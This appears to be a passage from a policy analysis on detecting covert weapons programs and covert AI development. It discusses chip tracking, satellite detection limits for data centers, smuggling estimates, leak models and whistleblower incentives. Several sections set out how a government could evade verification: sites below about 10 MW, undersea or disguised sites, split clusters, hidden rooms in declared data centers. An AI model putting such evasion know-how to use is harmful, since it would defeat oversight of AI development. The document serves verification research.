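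Researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. A report can be right about a country's intentions, for example, but wrong about its technical progress or the date of its first test. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass's comparison of assessments of India and Argentina, describes a 1969 British intelligence prediction that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct. But another British report that year said there would be six months' warning of a full-scale test, and no warning came.

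An agency can also score above 90 percent for accuracy while missing most hidden programs, because few countries have one. If 5 countries out of 100 had a hidden program, an agency that reported "no program" for every country would be right 95 percent of the time and would find none of the five programs.

The researchers even disagree about the mistaken American claims of 2002–03 that Iraq had revived its weapons programs. Montgomery, according to Koch in *Weapons grade*, sees them as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimation. Bollfrass sees them as a major exception. Recent evidence suggests that officials do tend toward false alarms. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false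 positives. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The study tested how individuals judge uncertainty, however, and an agency's finished report goes through more review.

Bollfrass also found that estimates tended to be better where the IAEA inspected more stringently, even if inspectors only checked declared plants. Estimates tended to be worse for programs that imported a lot, though imports ought to leave a trail. British and American agencies watched Khan buying for Pakistan and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. As in Iraq and Libya, the record of an order may reveal little about what the goods were for.

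### Why exposed programs cannot give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of programs found divided by the number that existed. The case histories give only the first number. If outsiders found four programs, their detection rate would be 80 percent if they missed one, but 20 percent if they missed 16.

The lags have a related problem, because a program enters the table only after it is found. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance each year of finding any given hidden program, so that finding one takes 20 years on average. Among programs that all started 25 years ago, about 28 percent would still be hidden, and the rest would have taken only about 10 years on average to find. Studying only the exposed programs would therefore make the average lag look about half as long as it is. The four lags in the table average about 12 years, but the typical lag for all secret programs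 could be much longer.

The record may also leave out successful detections. According to the National Academies, the United States had early indications of weapons efforts in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden and Switzerland, which allowed diplomats to press their leaders before the programs went far. Governments often keep such cases quiet to protect their sources, and scholars tend to write about famous failures. Nobody knows whether the missing successes outnumber the missing failures, so researchers cannot tell whether the true detection rate is higher or lower than the recorded one.

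### How much a nuclear state could hide

The National Academies estimated how much material a country with nuclear weapons could leave out of its declaration without inspectors detecting the omission through accounting. Even after checking all the records and measuring all the stocks, inspectors would probably be uncertain about at least 2 percent of the country's plutonium and 4 percent of its highly enriched uranium. The United States has 2.8 tons less plutonium than its records show.

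| Country | Uncertainty, in significant quantities | Weapons' worth it could probably hide |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | Several hundred |
| United States | 1,400 | Several hundred |
| France | 60 | One or two dozen |
| United Kingdom | 50 | One or two dozen |
| China | 40 | One or two dozen |
| Pakistan | 2 | One or two at most |
| Israel and India | 1 each | One or two at most |

A government that hid an amount equal to the whole uncertainty in inspectors' estimate would be taking a large risk. The Academies give the example of a country with 100 tons of material. Inspectors' estimate of the stock has a 95 percent chance of being within 2 tons of the truth, and they raise the alarm if the country declares over 2 tons less than they estimated. If the government leaves 0.4 tons out of its declaration, it has a 94 percent chance of escaping detection. By the same arithmetic, its chance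 is only 50 percent if it leaves out 2 tons, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and about 1 in 40 if it leaves out 4 tons. The Academies therefore put the amount a country could confidently hide at roughly a fifth of the uncertainty.

These estimates cover accounting alone, and a satellite or an informant might find material that the accounting missed. But the Academies did not expect satellites to help much, because a house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons and instruments can detect their radiation only from about 100 meters or less. They thought informants were the surest way to find a hidden store.

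Making new material in secret is harder. A reactor producing ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off as much heat as a small city, and the Academies doubted that anyone could hide it. A centrifuge plant with the same output might look like any large commercial building. They also cite a 1999 study in which experts from 26 IAEA member states modeled a network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East. The network would probably detect a secret reprocessing plant anywhere in the part of the region most suitable for one, but could detect a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of that area. The odds of discovery depend heavily on which technology a government chooses, and Iraq took this into account when it turned away from gaseous diffusion.

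### Combining sources of evidence

Since any one source can miss a program, governments and inspectors use several. If the sources are independent, the yearly chance that at least one of them finds a program is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where each p is the chance that one source finds it that year. Suppose satellites, trade records and informants each have a 30 percent chance. The chance that all three miss is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance of detection is about 66 percent. If the same deception fools all three, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 30 percent.

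Biopreparat's medicines business was a deception of this kind. Cover stories are less likely to fool insiders than any other source, although compartmentalization limits what each insider can report.

One source can also make another more useful, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. Satellite images alone had almost no chance of exposing Al Kibar, but they became very useful once analysts had the photographs from inside.

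Applying the formula year after year can overstate how many programs are found, because a cover that works in the first year will probably work in the second. If every program had a 26 percent chance of discovery each year, only about 5 percent would stay hidden for ten years. But suppose 26 percent is the average of two equal groups, careless programs with a 50 percent yearly chance of discovery and careful ones with a 2 percent chance. After ten years, about 41 percent of all the programs would still be hidden, nearly all of them careful ones.

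Adding sources also adds false alarms. If each of three independent sources wrongly flags an innocent country 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so about 14 percent of the time. Among 100 countries with two violators, that means about 14 false alarms and, at the 66 percent detection rate, one or two correct ones. Governments would need some way to tell them apart, which is why the Academies emphasize visits to suspicious sites.

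### Grimes's model of leaks

An insider exposed Biopreparat, and it would be useful to know how often insiders talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to keep quiet. His formula for the chance that a secret has leaked after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The part in brackets, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the earlier detection formula with each person treated as an independent source.

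Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. For each, he assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the scandal was exposed.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
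| Flawed FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For his main predictions, Grimes used the lowest leak rate, about 4 in a million. Biopreparat had about 30,000 people on weapons work, and Pasechnik defected 16 years after its creation in 1973. With these numbers, the formula gives an 84 percent chance of a leak over that period.

The 84 percent is based on almost no information about the Soviet Union, although it looks like a good fit. Because the NSA case also involved 30,000 people, the calculation just extends Grimes's assumption that the NSA's secret had even odds of lasting six years. At that rate, a secret has about a 16 percent chance of lasting 16 years.

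The estimated chance of a leak also depends heavily on how many people are counted. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups whose size changes, and his *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* used the general version again. If Biopreparat's weapons staff had grown steadily from zero to 30,000, the corrected formula would give about a 61 percent chance of a leak over 16 years. Grimes also says that only people who know about the deception should count. At the virus institute Vector, about 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared. If that share held across Biopreparat, only about 214 people would count, and the chance would fall to a little over 1 percent. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since many people without clearance guessed what they were working on.

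Grimes's leak rate, *p*, is weak evidence of how often secrets leak in a police state. The American leakers he studied could turn to newspapers, courts or elected politicians, whereas a Soviet scientist had the KGB inside the institute and had to reach a foreign government to expose anything. Grimes admits that using only exposed conspiracies may make *p* too high, though he thinks his generous staff counts more than make up for this. That may be true for the United States, but his cases can't be used to measure how much fear lowers the rate.

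Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to end the secret. His own examples cast doubt on this. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the 1960s, but it continued until 1972. The FBI chemist who exposed the forensic tests had first written hundreds of letters to his superiors. Early reports about Soviet germ weapons did not end that program either.

A treaty could try to raise the rate at which hidden programs are found. The National Academies discuss "societal verification", under which countries would make it a crime to take part in a banned program, require people to report violations to an international commission, and protect those who reported them. They argue that deceiving a whole workforce would be difficult if everyone knew that such work had to be declared. Biopreparat's scientists, by contrast, later claimed that nobody had told them about the Biological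 Weapons Convention. But informants would depend on protection from the government they were reporting, so that protection might be worth little to people who could not leave the country.

### The race between detection and completion

Finding a hidden program prevents a weapon only if it happens early enough. Baker notes that the older nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but that all the programs behind them were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Iraq, Libya and Syria fit this pattern. Luck played a large part in Iraq, where a lost war let inspectors in while the enrichment machines were still breaking down. Biopreparat had far more time, and the Soviet Union already had stockpiles and filling lines when Pasechnik defected.

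Governments also need time to act after they find a hidden program. The United States knew by the mid-1970s that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb. It cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979, many years before Pakistan had enough material, but Pakistan still built its weapons.

If a program needs *T* years to finish, and governments need *R* years to prove the violation and stop it, they have to find it within the first *T − R* years. If the yearly chance of detection is a constant *P*, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − (1 − P)^(T − R). The table assumes a two-year response, slightly less than the time between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's decree ending the program.

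| Time the program needs | Found in time, if P is 30% | Found in time, if P is 66% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 94% | Over 99% |
| 5 years | 66% | 96% |
| 3 years | 30% | 66% |
| 2 years or less | 0% | 0% |

The table is only an illustration, since a real program's chance of discovery changes over time and some responses are faster. Israel, for example, bombed Al Kibar about six months after it got the photographs. But a short program can escape a detection system that would almost certainly catch a long one. A government with a hidden stock of weapons material belongs in the last row, since the IAEA estimates it would need only weeks to make weapon parts. The Academies also thought that assembling weapons from a hidden stock was much more likely to escape detection than producing new material. Outsiders would have to find such a stock before the government decided to use it.

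## The chips, buildings and power that a hidden AI project needs

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the development of advanced AI. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence, or SI, is now the US government's official term for AI) and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The White House Accord, which six AI companies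 signed in September, asks them to maintain internal controls and outside audits but creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

A covert AI project is AI development hidden from an agreement that forbids or limits it. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence concerns proposals. Some of their assumptions can already be tested, because researchers count the world's AI chips and look for data centers from outside, and smugglers have been trying to get around American export controls for several years.

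### How small a violation could be

Most proposals would control chips, because training advanced AI takes many of them and only a few companies can make them. Proposals typically set a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which their limits would apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure. The lowest is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. One of the others sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷.

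Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach the threshold for each ban. The calculation takes the H100's peak speed from *Methodology*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's data center database, and assumes that the chips run at a third of that speed.

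| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 6 months | 48 years |
| 100 | 6 months | 5 years | 480 years |

The two proposals that set the line at 10²⁷ also cap processing speed, one at roughly the peak speed of 5,000 H100s and the other at roughly that of 50,000. Even under these proposals, inspectors would need to find sites with far fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Under MIRI's proposal, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the ban on large training runs in less than three weeks. Critics and supporters of verification can therefore disagree about whether cheating is detectable and both be right, if they have different thresholds in mind.

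### Counting the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, use Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders can already find out about AI chips. They report that, of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch located the facilities holding 15 percent and identified the companies that own 15.7 million. Both claims need adjusting.

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also implies a total near 20 million, because it describes an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of the total. Confusing the two units would mislead anyone counting physical chips,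 because a newer chip has the computing power of two or more H100s.

The 15 percent is also out of date. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. In late November it covered 96 data centers, whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Even at 79 percent coverage, Epoch would not have located about a fifth of the world's AI computing, and few of the owners were trying to hide it. Intelligence agencies could probably find much more, but they don't publish their counts.

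Tracing chips to their owners is inexact. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports, and does not track individual chips. It credits a chip to the cloud company that owns it, even if another firm rents it, and rental arrangements for particular data centers are often secret.

Beyond the 15.7 million, Chinese buyers own about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners holds 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous in that a cheat would have to collect every missing chip to reach it, but it also depends on tracing that nobody has done.

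The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. If an agreement took effect several years from now, the same percentage error would cover far more chips.

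### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop chips in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work, track every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

They expect monitoring to keep working even if the threshold falls a long way, because inspectors would check chips one by one. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, they could cut its power. New chips can be tracked because the industry has few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialized memory AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, and nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

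Inspectors can't use this last resort on undeclared chips, because they can't switch off a machine they haven't found. Controlling declared chips differs from finding undeclared ones in the same way that checking whether a nuclear declaration is correct differs from checking whether it is complete. As the threshold falls, the sites inspectors must find get smaller, employ fewer people and look more like ordinary buildings.

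AI would be easier to police than Iraq's enrichment program was in one respect. Iraqi workshops could finish the magnets for enriching uranium themselves, so Iraq could expand its program without importing controlled goods. No country could expand its stock of frontier chips this way today. If tracking of new chips worked, the hidden stock could not grow after the agreement began, so inspectors would mainly need to search for chips held back at the start.

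The analysis is narrower than its conclusions suggest. It covers specialized AI chips but not gaming chips or ordinary processors, though the two researchers note that AI developers are getting better at spreading training across such hardware. It also leaves out legal and political problems, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Syria kept the IAEA out of three suspicious sites for over a decade by refusing access, and better detection technology would not have changed that.

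### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main visible sign of a data center.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | What has similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
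| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The computers in a 10-megawatt site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In an American survey, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Towers alone can't identify a covert site, though, because 3 percent of a million small buildings is 30,000. An entire 0.1-megawatt facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container.

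The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a program for recognizing data centers that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the largest site it missed drew only 3.2 megawatts, the results are equally consistent with a detection limit of 4 or 5. The sample also included only data centers that people had already identified, and a government hiding one would not build it to look like them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

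Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of AI chips, yet lacks the obvious outdoor cooling fans that usually mark a large site. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. It looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and identifies a site from the combination.

Epoch usually learns of a site from a news report, a company announcement or a permit, and then uses satellite images to find the building and estimate its size. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. American companies usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints. A secret military project would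 publish none of this. Analysts would then be in the same position as the CIA before 2007, when it had pictures of the building at Al Kibar but listed its purpose as unknown.

Electricity records could help where a government shares them. A data center draws a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data showing that the United States has 137 identified mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Worldwide, somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers exceed 10 megawatts. Grid records would miss a site that generated its own power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider this possible for a state, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply such a load.

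### Al Kibar's heat and a data center's

If Al Kibar matched the North Korean reactor it resembled, it would have given off about 24 megawatts of heat. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one at the 10-megawatt limit would give off less than half as much. A data center that gave off as much heat as Al Kibar would hold around 24,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion.

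Photographs of the unfinished building exposed Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. Heat played no part in the discovery, because the reactor never ran. A hidden data center would likewise be easiest to recognize during construction, when its generators, chillers and power connection arrive. But a data center takes much less time to build than the six years Syria spent on its reactor, which leaves fewer chances for someone to take a revealing picture or copy a file.

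Water could hide the heat of a much larger site. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. They conclude that satellites would probably not detect the warming unless the water was shallow and calm. Listening devices would do slightly better, but analysts would struggle to identify the source of the noise.

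They nonetheless consider an underwater data center an unlikely way to cheat. Microsoft's full-scale test module, which sat off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 0.24 megawatts, and the hidden cluster would need more than 600 times as much. Submarine building is the closest existing industry to making the capsules. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and they do it in large shipyards that satellites can watch. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and they normally broadcast their positions.

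Repairs are the worst problem for an undersea site. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many faults in such clusters need a technician to unplug and clean a connector, which is barely possible inside a sealed capsule. A site on land also needs hands-on repairs, and therefore a regular staff who know the building exists. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and sites disguised as ordinary industry more likely than undersea ones.

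### How quickly the limit loses its value

A fixed detection limit is useful only while a dangerous project needs more computing power than the limit. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer chips, and newer chips do more work per watt. If the number of chips needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two, and would fall below 10,000 about a month later.

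The speed matters a great deal, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate each threshold at a single point in time and leave the speed to future research. The rates in the table are therefore assumptions. The last column is also based on the assumption that the project buys the newest chips each year. The calculation starts from 100 megawatts, and chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

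| Yearly fall in computing needed | Until 10,000 H100-equivalents suffice | Until 1,000 suffice | Until 10 MW suffices, with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |

Under any of these assumptions, a project would fall below the satellite limit in less time than outsiders took to find any of the four weapons programs. The quickest discovery, at Al Kibar, took about six years.

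A working system for tracking new chips would slow this down. A hidden project that could not buy new hardware would have to keep using its original chips, so its power use would fall only as fast as its need for computing, and the last column would not apply. Limits on research, if governments could enforce them, could also slow the improvement in methods.

Splitting a project among many small sites would have a similar effect to shrinking it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues warn that the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters would make inspections harder. However, each additional site is another that outsiders could discover. If a project had 100 sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being found that year would be about 63 percent.

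### Forbidden work inside a declared data center

A cheating government might not need a secret site. Iraq ran its first enrichment machines in Building 80 at Tuwaitha, on the same grounds as the reactors that inspectors visited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors follow an IAEA practice and compare a data center's design with the finished building to make sure it contains no hidden room full of chips.

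Inspectors would need to go inside, because outside measurements are too coarse. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of how much electricity a data center's computing equipment can draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The largest campus it has found by power, Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts for computing. A hidden room with 10,000 H100-equivalents would add about 1 percent, too little for such estimates to detect. Electricity meters inside the site could be much more accurate, but a meter with a 1 percent error would still leave a gap of 10 megawatts, about what the hidden room would draw, much like the margin of error in South Africa's uranium accounts.

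Hidden rooms are the simpler version of the problem. Building 80 contained machines that had no place in a declared research program, whereas the same AI chips can run a permitted service in the morning and forbidden training in the afternoon. This makes a data center more like a Soviet vaccine plant, whose fermenters could serve either purpose. But a data center has one advantage for inspectors, because computing leaves records that they can check. Koopmanschap and Barten list several ways of doing so:

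- Tamper-proof cameras would show whether anyone moved or rewired the chips.
- Instruments outside the chips would measure power use and network traffic, which differ between kinds of work.
- Inspectors would rerun part of a declared job and compare the result with the operator's.

Inspectors would monitor continuously at first, so the operator couldn't hide secret work by pausing it before they arrived, as Iraq did with its fuel irradiations. Rerunning a job checks only that the operator did the declared work. To rule out other work, inspectors would have to show that the declared jobs account for all the computing time, much as IAEA inspectors add up the uranium in each zone. Some methods depend on security features that older chips lack, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that parts of the task remain unsolved. They still consider it manageable because inspectors could always shut the facility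 down.

### Smuggled chips and Khan's centrifuges

Nobody has tried a worldwide system for tracking AI chips. The closest thing is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022 and became stricter a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects known smuggling cases and estimates how much smuggling went unnoticed.

In the largest case, American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. According to the indictment, that company "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it bought and sent most of it on to China through brokers. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived, between April and May 2025, and no court has yet tested the charges. According to a plea deal in a smaller case, involving a firm called Hao Global,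 1,776 H100s reached China. Other allegations come from reporters. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks located about 86,000. The difference might have an innocent explanation, and Epoch's calculations allow for none of those chips having been smuggled.

Chip smugglers have hidden behind front companies, as Khan's network did. But Khan's customers needed about 100 kinds of components and then had to assemble and operate the machines, so one seized shipment or missing part could hold up the whole program, whereas a smuggled server works when the buyer plugs it in. Chip smuggling is easier to detect in one respect. Khan's workshops were scattered, and no single manufacturer knew how many centrifuges existed, while Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, which made it possible to notice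 that 50,000 were missing.

Inspections by the seller did not always catch smuggling. One Chinese broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch still counts those chips as smuggled. The staff came to check that the equipment was properly installed and, like the IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha, were not there to look for the violation.

Governments can also compare exporters' and importers' trade records, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth media. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it does not show who smuggled them, and mistakes in customs records could account for some of it.

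Public allegations of chip diversion cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It bases that assumption partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because the number of undetected cases is unknown, as it is for secret weapons programs.

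Epoch's second method avoids this assumption by starting from the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each seems to sell, for a median estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The similar results are reassuring, but the two methods share some cases, and the number of chips per dealer is very uncertain.

The smuggling record overstates some of the difficulties of enforcing an AI agreement and understates others. Export controls have no inspectors to follow a chip once it crosses the border, so a system that registered every chip's location ought to lose fewer chips. But reporters found the Chinese market partly because selling these chips is legal in China and dealers advertise for customers. A covert government project would not need to advertise. Authorities also caught smugglers mostly after the chips had gone. That is enough to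 punish them, but an agreement would also need a way to find the chips.

### Estimates of what would escape

A researcher on the MIRI team that drafted the agreement with the 10²⁴ limit guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stressed that nobody knows. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them, and thinks it would probably be too low to be a major concern.

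The guess is less comforting given MIRI's own threshold of 10²⁴ calculations. By the arithmetic in the first table, 10,000 H100-equivalents in one place could reach it in two days, and 500,000 could reach it in under an hour. So the agreement would have to rely heavily on its restrictions on research, and on hidden chips being scattered among owners who could not easily combine them.

Other researchers are less confident that hidden sites can be found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspectors would struggle to find sites that are underwater or otherwise well concealed if their owners also keep good security. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also reviewed eight proposals, including a 2025 report by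 Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford that proposes satellites, power monitoring, whistleblower protection and interviews. They found that none of the eight examined whether such measures would still work as the threshold fell.

Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, is above the top of the MIRI researcher's range. The two numbers measure different things, since most smuggled chips are presumably running in ordinary Chinese data centers, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. But a declaration would also identify companies that bought smuggled chips and might lead American investigators to their suppliers, so those companies would have a reason to leave the chips out unless the agreement protected them.

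## The people and research that a hidden AI project needs

If inspectors can't find every hidden chip, detecting a covert AI project depends heavily on whether someone inside it would reveal it. Insiders helped expose all four weapons programs, though not always on purpose. The photographs that exposed Al Kibar, for example, came from a Syrian official's computer. Baker lists whistleblowers, spies and careless accomplices as sources of information about secret treaty violations. But a covert AI project might have far fewer insiders than the Soviet or Iraqi programs, and some of its research would need very little equipment.

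### How many people would know

MIRI's researchers have tried to count the people who can advance AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, then raised the total because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little information to count theirs.

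They also say that a much smaller group, probably numbering in the hundreds, is critical to the work. The evidence for that figure is thin. It is common opinion in the field, plus a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI research lab, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to build a leading model. Wider definitions give much larger numbers, such as the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

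The credits on published models are a better guide to the size of a single project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out suppliers' staff and the people who built and maintained the data centers, who might also notice signs of a hidden project. But a government hiding a project would try to use a smaller team than a company advertising its success.

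The leak formula that Grimes built from American scandals gives a rough estimate of the chance that a secret gets out. If 500 people know about a covert AI project for two years, the chance that any of them gives it away is about 0.4 percent at the lowest leak rate he derived, about 4 in a million per person per year. The table also uses his highest rate and a third rate, one person in a thousand, which is only an assumption.

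| People who know | Lowest published rate (4 in a million) | Highest published rate (245 in a million) | Assumed rate (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1% | 7% | 24% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 21% | 54% |
| 1,254 | 1% | 41% | 76% |

The formula somewhat understates the odds for large, talkative groups because it allows for no more than one leak a year on average, and it leaves out discovery by outsiders. The choice of rate matters more than anything else in the table, but nobody has measured it for AI researchers. Grimes thinks conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people know about them, not because their members are unusually discreet. If he is right, a small AI team would be much harder to expose than Biopreparat was, even if its members were no more loyal.

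### What might persuade them to talk

Grimes estimated his rates from scandals in which insiders mostly had to come forward without encouragement. An agreement could do a good deal to encourage insiders to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would cancel any contract that forbids people to report violations, set up confidential channels for reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

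*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, since they can't report a false declaration without knowing what it contains. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to keep them quiet. Biopreparat's scientists had neither this access to declarations nor regular meetings with inspectors.

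Intelligence services could also look for informants, for example through stings in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project and see who accepts. Stings would also make people suspect that real offers were traps, as Iraq's scientists did when Khan's middleman approached them.

Some AI researchers would also have a personal reason to report a covert project. In a 2023 survey cited in MIRI's draft, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Someone who believes this might take large risks to stop a secret project. But the government would choose the project's staff, and it could tell them that a rival country was already cheating. Soviet officials told recruits a similar story about the United States, which helped keep them working.

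Whistleblowers would still depend on protection from the government they were reporting, and asylum helps only those who can reach a border or an embassy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that a small group of well-vetted people under surveillance might keep a project hidden despite whistleblower programs and interviews, and rates the effectiveness of both methods as unclear.

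### Ordinary products as cover

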